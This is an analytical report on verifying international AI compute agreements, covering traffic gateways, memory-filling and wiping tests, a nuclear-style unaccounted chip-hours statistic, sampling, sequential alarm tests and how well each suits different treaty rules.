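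If the systems accept answers that match only approximately, an owner could send undeclared information through the remaining differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at up to 40 megabits per second for 200,000 chips generating text at full capacity, enough to move a one-terabyte model out in under three days. Requiring exact matches would close the leak. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that software on an ordinary processor reproduced, down to the last bit, a small model's calculations on several Nvidia chips. A verifier might therefore not need the same chips as the owner.

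Keeping this record takes almost no computing time, because the gateway delays each message by perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds without interrupting the chips. But the owner has to store a lot of data. If each chip at the model site generated 2,000 tokens per second, and each token left in its own message of about 200 bytes, the owner would have to keep 3.5 petabytes a day. At $90 for two terabytes, drives to hold 90 days of data would cost about $14 million, less than 1% of the price of 100,000 H100s.

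But the gateway cannot measure idle time, because an idle chip and a chip working on a secret model that is still inside the data center both send nothing out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents the results of hidden work from being removed but does not directly prevent the work itself. They suggest adding taps on the connections inside the data center.

Smaller boundaries would narrow the gap. Cankaya suggests that for inference, each boundary could enclose only a few hundred chips. A group of 256 chips at 40% MFU would need about three years to perform 10^25 FLOP alone. If it shared the work with other groups, their exchanges would appear in the record. The boundary for a declared training run would have to be much larger, or the taps would have to handle far more data.

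Nobody has yet tested a full gateway. A software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect specialized hardware to reach that speed, since other researchers have built similar traffic filters that do.

### Memory as a stock

A verifier could show directly that a chip is idle by filling its memory. An H100 has a fixed 80 GB of memory, so if the verifier's own data fills 79 GB, at most 1 GB is left for anything else. A verifier can take a physical inventory of memory, but not of chip-hours, because the total space stays the same even when data is copied or deleted. Filling the memory also limits what the chip can compute, because a chip works slowly unless the model it is running is in its own memory. At two bytes per parameter, 1 GB holds half a billion parameters, about a thousandth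 of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

However, an inventory taken at noon doesn't show what happened at eleven. To cover an idle period, the verifier has to fill the memory at the start and keep checking it.

In the simplest version, the verifier sends the chip enough random numbers to fill 99% of its memory and asks for them back at the end. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so they take up the full space. The chip might still use some of that space in the meantime and restore the numbers before the check, which theorists call catalytic computation. There are reasons to think this adds little to what the chip could do with the remaining 1%, but they rest on unproved assumptions.

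Sending 80 GB to every chip is slow, so a second version sends only a short random seed, which the chip expands into a large block of data using a function designed to be slow to compute. The verifier then sends a series of new seeds. Each selects some of the stored bits, and the chip must quickly report whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. With the data in memory, the chip can answer in time. If it had deleted more than a small part, recreating what was missing would take at least ten times the interval between seeds.

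This would measure idleness, because answering the questions takes all of the chip's time. It could therefore run only on chips that are otherwise idle.

The method has several weak points. A real server also has disks, ordinary processors and other AI chips, which could store the data or help with the answers. Disks are easy to rule out in principle, because an H100 reads its own memory about 300 times faster than it reads data from a disk. Ordinary processors are harder to rule out, because AI chips don't have a large advantage at counting bits. Matrix multiplication would suit AI chips better, but nobody has yet worked out a secure version. The analysis also doesn't cover many connected chips. If each of the model site's chips had 1 GB left, the site would have 100 terabytes, so a verifier would also need to know that the chips could not pool it.

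A verifier may not need to fill memory. If an agreement requires chips to stay off, inspectors can unplug them or check that the building draws little power. If the agreement allows only one approved model, technicians from both sides could set up the servers together at a neutral site. Filling memory would be most useful for chips that switch between work and idleness too often for inspectors to unplug them.

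Researchers have also considered letting the chips do useful work during the test. The verifier would fill the memory with scrambled data and supply a program that can process the data without revealing how to unscramble it. The known ways to build such programs make the computation far too slow for practical use.

### Probing a T4 and an H100

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) measured how an H100 and a T4, a small Nvidia chip from 2018, respond to tests of this kind. In three of the four tests, the chip repeatedly solves problems, which it does more slowly if it is also doing other work. The fourth checks whether a block of data is still in the chip's own memory.

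| Test | What the chip has to do | Chip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Find an input whose hash is below a set value | T4 | Slower with a language model on the chip, and slower still with a larger one |
| Sequential delay | Square large numbers many times in a row | T4 | Steadier times than the puzzles, also disturbed by language models |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply 32,768 × 32,768 matrices until a result meets a target | H100 | Delays grow with the size of the other model |
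| Memory residency | Hash 60 GB of stored data at a random moment | H100 | More than 350 milliseconds slower if the data is outside the chip's memory |

The first three tests can measure how much of a chip's capacity was idle. A verifier who knows how fast an undisturbed chip solves the problems can compare that speed with the observed one, and any shortfall is capacity that went to something else. But the verifier needs many results, because the time to solve a hash puzzle is random, with a standard deviation as large as its average. The average over n puzzles therefore has a relative uncertainty of 1/√n. Detecting a secret job that takes 3.2% of a chip's capacity again requires an uncertainty of about 1%, which takes 10,000 puzzles. The verifier would also have to know the chip's normal speed at least that precisely.

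In a ten-minute trial, Monfared and colleagues ran the three continuous tests alongside language models. All three tests noticeably increased power use, and the hash puzzles and sequential delays also noticeably slowed the models.

Solving puzzles on idle chips would not slow any useful work, but it would waste electricity. If an idle chip draws a quarter of its normal power, as assumed earlier, then solving puzzles on 10,000 otherwise idle chips for 90 days would take an extra 23 GWh, or 7.5% of what the model site uses at full load in that time. The puzzles would also make idle chips draw power like busy ones, so the verifier could no longer use power readings to tell them apart, which is one of the better uses of those readings.

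The memory test added almost nothing to power use and barely slowed the models, because it ran only at random moments within two-minute windows. But it takes up a large part of the GPU's memory. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same H100, the model and the test data did not both fit, so part of the test data moved to the server's main memory and the response became visibly slower.

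A memory-filling test measures free space rather than idle time. With 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB filled, the remaining 20 GB can hold a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each. To show that a chip was idle, a verifier would have to fill far more of its memory. On an idle chip, this would take no computing time from other work and use little power, and the verifier could still use the electricity meter as a second check.

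Monfared and colleagues describe their results as signals rather than proof. They did not set alarm thresholds or calculate how often the tests would raise a false alarm or miss other work, so a verifier could not yet quantify the error in the idle term.

### Wiping the memory

Filling memory also erases whatever was there before. In samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, the engineering company Amodo Design reports its first experiments with using this to clear a data center. The verifier sends a seed, and each machine fills its memory with labels that it calculates in a chain:

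label of location n = hash(n, labels of certain earlier locations)

The verifier then asks for labels at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. The processor in Amodo's test server could compute about 41,000 hashes in that time, but the engineers arranged the chain so that recreating a deleted label takes at least 65,536 hashes. A machine can therefore answer in time only if it has kept the labels, which leaves almost no room for older data.

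In a first trial on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the program erased an attached drive and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 MB of memory. The engineers then measured hashing speeds on a server with H200s. With one long chain, filling 130 GB would have taken about 61 hours, because the machine must calculate about 2,000 labels for every one it keeps. Dividing the memory into many shorter chains greatly reduced the time. The engineers estimate that filling the memory of a server unit that has Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

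The disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB per second slowed sharply after the first 12 GB and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, the 15 terabytes in a GB200 unit would take about 24 hours. If the same times applied to the model site, wiping would cost this share of its computing time:

| How often the site is wiped | Memory only, 43 minutes | Memory and disks, 24 hours |
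|---|---|---|
| Once in 90 days | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Every week | 0.4% | 14% |
| Every day | 3.0% | All of it |

A wipe does not measure idle time either, so the verifier still doesn't know whether a chip was idle or working in secret the day before. But if the gateway has recorded all traffic, any secret results must have left in that traffic or been erased. If they were erased, the owner gained nothing from the chip-hours. This protects against secret training better than against secret inference, whose results can be valuable even if they are only a few words long.

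Wiping only the memory is practical to do every week, but a secret model could survive on the disks. The engineers also note that all connected machines have to be wiped at the same time, since data could otherwise move between them, and that network switches have memory too. To shorten the process, they plan to test writing to several disks in parallel and to study data centers that keep their disks apart from the AI chips.

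## What discrepancy statistic could replace material unaccounted for?

A verifier who has counted the chips, checked the declared jobs and tested the idle chips still has to combine the results into one figure. The published proposals describe what that figure should show but don't give a formula for it. Scher and Thiergart expect a data center operator to argue that too few unverified chip operations or chip-hours remain to carry out a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it has not trained a model above some limit by showing that the FLOP of all its verified workloads add up to the total capacity of its data centers.

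Both ideas lead to the same subtraction, which gives the unaccounted compute:

U = A − D − I

Unexplained chip-hours, U = A − D − I, could replace material unaccounted for. A is the number of available chip-hours, D is the number that verified declared work explains, and I is the number for which the verifier has confirmed that the chips were idle or out of service. This formula is derived from these proposals and is not an established standard. For example, 1,000 chips provide 100,000 chip-hours in 100 hours. If verified jobs explain 80,000 and the verifier has confirmed 15,000 as idle, U is 5,000.

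### An upper bound rather than an estimate

The expected value of U, unlike that of material unaccounted for (MUF), depends on an assumption about efficiency, because the verifier calculates D from the declared FLOP and an assumed model FLOP utilization (MFU).

In the earlier example, the verifier assumed an MFU of 50%, but the model site's honest owner reached 40%. All the chips were busy, so I is zero and U is the unexplained 43 million chip-hours, a fifth of the total. Those chip-hours could perform 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% MFU, or 7.8 × 10^25 at 50%, so the owner cannot rule out six or seven secret runs of 10^25 FLOP, even though it has hidden nothing.

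U is still useful as an upper limit. D is never too large if the assumed MFU is at least as high as any the owner could reach, and I is never too large if the verifier counts only confirmed idle time and downtime. If the verifier has also found all the chips, the hidden chip-hours cannot exceed U. At the model site, the verifier could report that the owner hid at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but not that 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP are missing. A MUF of 3 kg, by contrast, is an estimate of the missing material, and the true amount could be larger or smaller.

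A negative value also means something different for U than for MUF. Measurement error alone makes MUF negative about half the time at a plant with no diversion. If U is negative, the owner has declared more work than the known chips could have done at the assumed MFU. Either the declaration is false, the site has extra chips, or the assumed MFU is too low.

Kimpson and colleagues use the same kind of upper bound to state how much hidden work a power meter can rule out. Their bound is the smaller of two limits. The energy limit rises with declared work, because the energy used by that work is uncertain. The capacity limit falls as declared work increases, because the chips have less time left for other work. With only a power meter and a check of the number format, the bound is highest when declared work takes up 42% of peak capacity. The model site, at 40%, is close to this worst case.

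The bound falls as the verifier learns more. The last column applies each share to the model site's peak capacity of 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP:

| What the verifier knows | Upper bound on hidden work, share of peak capacity | At the model site, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power use, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^26 |
| Also the energy the declared jobs need, from repeating them | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
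| Also that hidden operations need at least as much energy as the AI calculations tested | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Also that the chips were in use throughout, not cold | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| Also the overhead power, measured directly | 0.030 | 2.3 × 10^25 |

The figures for the model site are rough because the measurements come from single A100s, and every row after the first assumes that the verifier knows the chips' clock speed. Even in the last row, two secret runs of 10^25 FLOP could go undetected.

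### Errors that do not average out

A verifier who does not want to burden honest owners could use a best estimate of MFU instead of a deliberately high one. For an honest owner, U would then be close to zero on average, and the verifier could test it against a threshold, as inspectors test MUF. The test depends on the standard deviation of U, which has roughly this form if the errors in its three terms are independent:

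sigma U² = A²δA² + D²(δs² + δr²/k) + I²δI²

δA and δI are the relative errors in the available and idle chip-hours. D comes from k jobs of similar size, each with its own random error δr, and all of them share a systematic error δs. Suppose the verifier's estimate of MFU has a random error of 20% for each job, and the site ran 400 jobs. The random part shrinks to 1% of the total. But if the verifier has misjudged the speed of the site's network, and this changes the MFU of every job by 10%, the error is still 10% after 400 jobs.

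A nuclear operator can reduce the systematic error of a scale by recalibrating it with a known weight. The nearest equivalent for MFU would be for the verifier to run a reference job on the owner's chips, but the owner's engineers may have tuned their own jobs much better than the reference job.

The next table gives plausible sizes for four errors at the model site. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% MFU takes 6.9 million chip-hours.

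| Source of error | Assumed size | Chip-hours | Does it average out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chips that the count overlooked | 1% of chips | 2.2 million | No |
| Time lost to failures | A tenth of a 6% loss | 1.3 million | Mostly |
| Counting training FLOP with the simple rule of 6 per parameter per token | 6% | 13 million | No |
| Assumed MFU | 10% | 22 million | No |

The first two errors are smaller than the secret run, and a more detailed calculation would remove most of the third. The error in MFU is about three times as large as the run, and the verifier has no simple way to reduce it.

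Comparing operations instead of chip-hours leads to a similar limit. Suppose the verifier can estimate the total FLOP performed at the model site with a systematic error of 10%, or 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a smaller error than the estimators achieved in the test on two V100s. If the smallest detectable loss is 3.3 standard deviations, the verifier could reliably detect a hidden run only if the run used at least about 10^26 FLOP. Detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP would again require an error of about 1%.

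Observing the site for a whole year would increase the absolute error. The declared work would be 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the smallest detectable total of hidden work would rise to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the error took a new random value each quarter, it would partly cancel, and the limit would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

### What could serve as a significant quantity?

The closest figures AI has to the significant quantity are the legal thresholds for training compute, which are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California. The US government also used 10^26 in a temporary reporting rule under Executive Order 14110.

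These thresholds determine which developers have extra obligations, and a model does not suddenly become dangerous when its training passes one. Baker and colleagues avoid giving a precise threshold for large-scale computing because a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time, and a small difference in compute tends to make a small difference in performance. They use "large-scale" to mean thousands of AI chips working for several months. At the model site's speed and efficiency, 3,000 chips would perform 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, so 10^25 is a reasonable figure for the lower end of that range.

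Cankaya leaves open how much secret work would defeat an agreement to slow AI development. It might take one secret training run or several, and a training threshold does not indicate how much secret inference would matter.

A fixed threshold also becomes harder to enforce as sites grow, just as 8 kg of plutonium is harder to detect at a larger reprocessing plant. The table assumes that each site works at 40% MFU for 90 days:

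| Chips | Declared work, FLOP | Largest error that still allows detection of 10^25 FLOP | Largest error that still allows detection of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 9.7% | Site too small for such a run |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Worldwide sales of AI computing capacity have been growing roughly 2.5-fold a year. If the model site's capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the error allowed for detecting 10^25 FLOP would fall from 1% to 0.4% after one year and 0.16% after two.

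The verifier could divide a large site into smaller areas and close a separate balance for each, but this helps only if the connections between areas are too slow for their chips to train one model together, as in the groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart propose. With an error of 9.7%, a run of 10^25 FLOP inside one area of 10,000 chips would be detectable. If the connections were fast, the owner could spread the run over ten areas, with only 10^24 FLOP in each. Adding up the ten balances would not help much if the same wrong MFU affected all of them.

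### Checking a sample instead

A verifier who repeats a random sample of declared jobs can avoid much of this uncertainty. Suppose a share p of the records is false. The chance that n randomly chosen checks find at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If all n checks are clean, the verifier can be 95% confident that p is no larger than the value at which this chance reaches 95%. That value is approximately 3/n. Cankaya gives these limits:

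| Clean checks | Largest false share, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The limit does not depend on the size of the site or on an assumed MFU. If every record at the model site represents the same amount of computing, 3,000 clean checks limit the false part of the declared work to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirtieth of a 10^25 FLOP run. The balance with a 10% error could miss ten such runs.

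The calculation assumes that every check of a false record finds the problem. If a check finds it only half the time, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The verifier must also choose records in proportion to the chip-hours they claim. If every record were equally likely to be chosen, 3,000 checks of a list containing a million chatbot requests and one false training run would almost certainly miss the run.

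The checks can take a lot of compute. Cankaya considers zero-knowledge proofs, which would let an owner prove that a calculation produced a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. With one existing method, a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes an A100 about 13 minutes. At a site with 200,000 chips, setting aside 100 would allow about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof passed, they would limit the false share of that day's answers to 0.028%. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that the same limit would require ten times as many chips.

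However, a sample of records covers only work the owner recorded. If the owner uses 6.9 million chip-hours for a secret run and reports them as idle, no job record is false and all 3,000 checks pass. Those chip-hours still appear in U, because the verifier cannot confirm that the chips were idle. Sampling therefore tests whether the recorded work is genuine, and the balance limits how much work could have gone unrecorded.

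The methods also support each other. The verifier can't trust D without the sample, and, as Baker and colleagues point out, compute accounting limits how much computing power an owner can use to forge records.

The verifier could also sample chip-hours instead of job records. It would pick a random chip and a random hour and demand evidence of what the chip was doing then. The secret run would turn up in about 96 of 3,000 picks. This works only if evidence already exists for every chip-hour, including idle ones. Shavit's snapshots of chip memory come closest, although they would not by themselves prove that a chip was idle.

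### The parallel with D and MUF − D

Nuclear inspectors combine a balance with a sample in a similar way. In its manual on safeguards statistics, the IAEA (1982) defines an error as the difference between a measured value and the true one, and a mistake as a difference between the reported value and the measured one, whether accidental or deliberate. Sigma MUF allows for errors but not for mistakes, so inspectors also need the D statistic.

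A verifier could correct U in the same way. An owner who attributes secret work to declared jobs can make U equal zero on paper. The verifier would check n of the N segments in the owner's record and scale up the chip-hours that turn out to be false:

corrected U = U from the owner's figures + (N/n) × sum of (owner's chip-hours − verifier's chip-hours)

Suppose the model site's record consists of 100,000 segments of 2,160 chip-hours each, and 3,200 of them describe jobs that never ran. A random sample of 1,000 segments contains 32 of these on average. Scaling up to the full record gives 32 × 2,160 × 100, or about 6.9 million chip-hours, which is the amount hidden.

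The result of an inspection depends on which segments the verifier chooses. If the verifier checks 1,000 segments, the corrected U has a standard deviation of about 1.2 million chip-hours, even if every check is exact. With 100 segments, the standard deviation is 3.8 million, and there is a 4% chance that the sample contains no false segment. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* describes the same problem for falsified nuclear data. It also splits the variance of MUF − D into three components, so that inspectors can see which one limits detection of a particular kind of falsification. A verifier of compute could use a similar breakdown to decide whether to check more segments or to check each one more precisely.

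The parallel fails if the owner exaggerates every segment a little. A nuclear inspector can weigh the same can that the operator weighed and find it 3% too light. A verifier who repeats a job learns how long it takes on the verifier's chips, but not how long it took on the owner's. A 3% difference could come from hidden work or from less skillful engineering. The correction can therefore expose invented jobs, but to detect exaggerated times for jobs that really ran, the verifier again needs to know the MFU.

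### Following U from week to week

Hidden work that is too small to detect in one balance may become visible over several. Safeguards statisticians use Page's test for this, which keeps a running sum of the discrepancies:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − c)

Here x(t) is the discrepancy in period t, divided by its standard deviation, and c is an allowance, often set at 0.5. The sum starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit, such as 4. If nothing is missing, x(t) averages zero, and subtracting the allowance keeps bringing the sum back to zero. If a little is missing in every period, the sum climbs.

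Suppose the verifier closes a balance at the model site every week, with a random error of 3.2% of that week's chip-hours. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP spread evenly over the 90 days would also use 3.2% of each week's chip-hours, so it would raise x by 1. Testing each week separately with a threshold of 1.65 would give a 26% chance of detecting the run each week, but would also raise two or three false alarms a year. With these settings, Page's test would take about eight weeks on average to detect the run and would raise a false alarm about once every six years.

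These figures assume the errors are independent from week to week, which is not true of nuclear balances. Successive balances share a measured stock, so an error in measuring it raises one MUF and lowers the other, while a badly calibrated instrument pushes many MUFs in the same direction. Statisticians therefore convert the series into standardized MUF by subtracting from each MUF the value that the earlier ones predict, then dividing the remainder by its standard deviation. This requires the covariance matrix, a table of how the errors in every pair of periods are related.

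Burr and Hamada (2014) compared standardized MUF with a method that ignores the covariance matrix and estimates the normal pattern from the MUF series. Standardized MUF worked better, assuming the matrix was correct. With modest errors in the matrix, it still worked well across a large number of idealized plants, but not necessarily at any particular plant.

For U, the main problem is the assumed MFU. If the verifier assumes 44% but the owner reaches 40%, the weekly x is nearly 3 too high, and Page's test raises a false alarm after about two weeks. The verifier could subtract the site's usual U, much as in Burr and Hamada's second method. But if the owner has been doing secret work from the beginning, the usual U already includes that work.

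Detection is harder still if the baseline drifts. Suppose the verifier correctly assumes 40%, and the owner's engineers then raise the MFU to 44%. If the owner declares the additional work, U becomes negative and the verifier learns that the assumption is out of date. But the owner could keep declaring the same number of FLOP each week and use the 9% of chip-hours this frees for secret work. U would stay at zero every week, so neither Page's test nor standardized MUF would detect anything. Over 90 days, the owner could perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in secret. The tests are therefore reliable only if the verifier keeps measuring, independently of the owner, how efficiently the declared jobs can run.

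Repeated observation helps more when the verifier is looking for a pattern rather than a small excess. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the roughly once-a-second rise and fall in power as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. The most effective disguise they tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a whole day, their method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With one test a day, a site would have about a 9% chance of at least one false alarm in 90 days. Other workloads with a similar rhythm can also trigger the method, and detecting a training run does not show how many FLOP it used.

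Kimpson tested a monitor on one H200. The monitor learns the electric current of declared work and raises an alarm when three of five successive readings look different. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, the model site's 216 million chip-hours would produce about 25 million false alarms. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but a large site would need a much lower false alarm rate.

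Kimpson's monitor also depends on a good baseline. When the reference recordings left out idle time, its alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so a verifier would notice the problem immediately. When the recordings contained training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. Testing it with known training exposed one kind of silent failure but not another. Similarly, U fails visibly if the assumed MFU is too high and silently if it is too low.

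### After an alarm

When MUF is too large, nuclear inspectors can measure the material again. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by re-establishing a plant's physical inventory, although this is slow and expensive. A verifier of compute can count the chips again but can't remeasure past chip-hours, so it has to rely on records to find out how they were used.

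Baker and colleagues suggest that owners might keep some records for only a few days to protect users' data, especially if no discrepancy has appeared. With a 90-day balance, most of the relevant records would then be gone before the alarm, so the verifier would need to close the balance more often or require longer storage. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data costs about 0.01% as much as processing it, so confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost. Large customers could store their own data, or the owner could keep only a random sample. Cankaya argues that keeping records longer also lets the verifier examine them again with better software, so an owner who cheats now has to guess what future software will detect.

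Baker and colleagues propose increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in earlier arms control agreements. At the model site, the owner could explain the 43 million chip-hours by showing that its engineers had reached an MFU of only 40%.

If the explanation is not convincing, the verifier can investigate the site further by checking more chips and jobs or interviewing more employees. It could also watch the owner repeat a declared job. An honest owner would reach about 40% again, but a dishonest one could deliberately run the job slowly. The verifier would therefore need its own engineers to try to make the job run faster.

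After that, the two sides could agree to more intrusive checks. Automated tests that normally report only whether the owner complied could release more information, and eventually the verifier's staff could read the owner's code. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, shutting down the model site would cost $4.8 million a day. The shutdown would stop any secret work still in progress there, but would not explain the chip-hours already missing. The parties could also impose part of a penalty, or a full penalty with some probability, so that an owner could not commit a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones.

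All these responses require judging whether the discrepancy is a fault or an attempt to cheat. Cankaya points out that a failed check is not enough to tell, because a random hardware error, a bug in the verifier's software and a forged record can all produce the same mismatch. The checks deter owners less if they can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya therefore recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on an investigation procedure that ends by attributing each discrepancy to a fault or to cheating.

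In Cankaya's design, an owner who cannot produce the data behind a recorded hash fails the check outright. If the owner produces the data but repeating the calculation gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate. Random memory errors are an unlikely explanation. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 such errors per billion hours of memory device operation. Even if each AI chip contained ten of these devices, the chance of such an error in 3,000 rechecked chip-hours would be less than one in a thousand. A software difference or a wrongly recorded setting would be a more plausible innocent cause.

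Cankaya also wants the two sides to agree on a maximum rate of faults, partly because a verifier's device could be designed to fail in ways that leak information about the owner's data, one bit at a time. But tolerating faults weakens the sampling result. If 3,000 checks produce one mismatch and the parties dismiss it without finding the cause, the 95% limit on false records rises from 0.10% to 0.16%, or to 0.21% if they dismiss two.

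## Which agreements on AI need a closed compute balance?

A compute balance with a 10% error could miss several secret training runs at the model site. How much this matters depends on what countries have agreed to. Some rules require no account of how anyone used their chips, while others require far more detail than a compute total can give.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The verifier checks that declared work took place as described, that this work follows the rules, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. A compute balance belongs to the third task, and many rules don't require all four. The table applies this to five possible rules, with rough tolerances for a site like the model site over 90 days:

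| Rule | What the verifier must establish | Tolerable error | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips owned | Number of chips | From a few thousand chips to several percent, depending on the purpose | Hidden sites |
| Shutdown | Power close to zero | About 1 MW | Chips moved elsewhere, unmetered generators |
| No training above a threshold | Limit on unexplained computing | About 1% for 10^25 FLOP, 10% for 10^26 | Unknown MFU, runs spread over several sites |
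| Only approved models may run | Which model did each job | A small share of jobs | Jobs that left no record |
| No forbidden uses | Content of each job | Sometimes a single answer | The user's intentions |

### Limits on owning chips or switching them on

Under a cap, a country may own up to a set number of chips and use them as it likes. The verifier needs a chip ledger and a search for hidden sites, but doesn't need to know what the chips did. The tolerable error depends on the reason for the cap. If two countries each accept a limit of one million chips to stay roughly level, 50,000 extra chips would give one country only a 5% advantage. But those chips could perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% MFU, so the same error would be far too large if the cap was meant to prevent secret training.

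At 1.4 kW per chip, a hidden site with 50,000 chips would draw 70 MW, while one with 3,200 chips, enough for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, would draw 4.5 MW. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for such sites with satellites, infrared images, electricity data, customs records and financial records. It also lists ways to hide one, such as building it underground, placing it in a power plant or pumping its heat into a large body of water, and warns that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

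The parties would also have to define which chips count. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the same total rated speed as 33 H100s. At that ratio, about 9,700 gaming cards would match the rated speed of 3,200 H100s, although gaming cards are harder to combine into a large cluster.

A shutdown is easier to verify than any limit on how a site uses its chips. Declared work is zero, so the verifier doesn't have to assume an MFU to account for it. Suppose the meters at the model site show 1 MW, and the verifier assumes that all of it goes to chips drawing 700 watts each. That would power about 1,430 chips, which could perform 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% MFU. Even a large error in converting energy to computation hardly matters here because the site uses so little energy, although energy is a poor measure of computation at a busy site.

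The owner would have to unplug the chips rather than leave them idle. If an idle chip draws a quarter of its normal power, as assumed earlier, 100,000 idle chips would draw 35 MW, enough to run 25,000 of them at full load. The verifier would also need seals or a chip count, in case the owner moved chips to another site.

Economic harm is a bigger obstacle to powering down chips than verification is. Harack, Trager and colleagues mention the option only in a footnote to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They leave it out of their analysis because it would significantly damage a country's AI industry.

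### A ceiling on training

A ban on training above a threshold depends most on a compute balance, because the verifier has to show that unexplained computing is too small for a forbidden run. At the model site, the upper limit on unexplained computing for an honest owner was 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the verifier's assumptions hold, this limit rules out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP at that site, but not one of 10^25. Visiting the building would not settle whether a smaller run took place, and Wasil and colleagues expect that inspectors will probably need chips that log their own activity to detect unauthorized training.

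The threshold applies to a model, but a balance covers only one site. An owner with 20 sites like the model site could perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP of secret training at each, only 1.6% of the declared work there, and reach 10^26 in total. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many data centers with little loss of efficiency, so they want rules to cover small data centers too. Baker and colleagues note that an owner could also combine undeclared work at known sites with work at hidden ones. They suggest setting the limit for each kind of work at half the overall limit.

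The verifier has less to do if it accounts only for training. According to Baker and colleagues, a rule about development doesn't require the verifier to check what the chips did in inference, provided it can establish how much compute went to development and how much to inference. One way to establish this is to lock some chips into small, poorly connected groups like those Scher and Thiergart propose.

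Harack and colleagues call such restrictions blunt. The restrictions reveal very little about the owner's work, which makes them easier for governments to accept, but they can also slow permitted work. They make a forbidden run slower and more expensive but don't make it impossible. Harack and colleagues think a true ban would need finer controls, so the verifier's automated checks would need access to more information. The division between training and inference is also becoming less useful, because developers increasingly use inference to generate training data.

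### Rules about single jobs

No compute balance could detect a single forbidden answer. A 10,000-token answer from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model takes about 8 × 10^15 FLOP, which the model site performs in a fifth of a millisecond. The site could produce 38 billion such answers in 90 days if it did nothing else.

Random checks work better than a balance, but the 0.1% limit from 3,000 clean checks would still allow 38 million forbidden answers. Such checks might be enough to enforce a rule on which models may run, if the aim is to prevent large-scale use of an unapproved model, but they would almost certainly miss a single request for help with a biological weapon.

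The checks could still deter repeated violations. Cankaya uses a principle from cryptography: an owner who wants to remain undetected will not cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If the loss is 100 times the gain, a chance of just over 1% is enough. With 3,000 checks, the chance reaches 1% when about 130,000 of the 38 billion answers are forbidden, assuming that checking a forbidden answer always reveals that it is forbidden.

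That assumption is doubtful for rules about use. Harack and colleagues point out that a request to find weaknesses in a computer system may come from a security tester or a criminal, and the model's answer could be the same for both. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is much easier, because it requires no judgment about the user.

Some rules require work rather than forbid it. If a company promises to run a certain model for its customers and not a cheaper one, the verifier can check a sample of the answers and ignore everything else the site does.

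### Are totals enough?

In a 2026 working paper, Cankaya considers an agreement between the United States, China and other countries that would require developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable, report their systems during and after training, deploy only approved systems, and prevent forbidden uses such as fraud. Cankaya argues that knowing a model's total training FLOP, or how much of a site's compute went to training, would tell a verifier little about compliance with any of these four rules.

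Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass a model makes. The hardest violation to detect would be an approved model secretly doing forbidden work, and Cankaya expects a system that could detect this to catch unapproved models and secret training as well. Cankaya also asks readers whether this goal is too ambitious.

Requiring the owner to store detailed records would be excessive for a cap or a shutdown, because the verifier would not need them. For the four rules in the example, though, Cankaya's argument is convincing. Baker and colleagues also consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse to verify most of the rules they discuss. But totals are still needed, because records of individual jobs can't reveal a job that the owner never recorded. Cankaya keeps resource accounting as an additional defense against hidden work.

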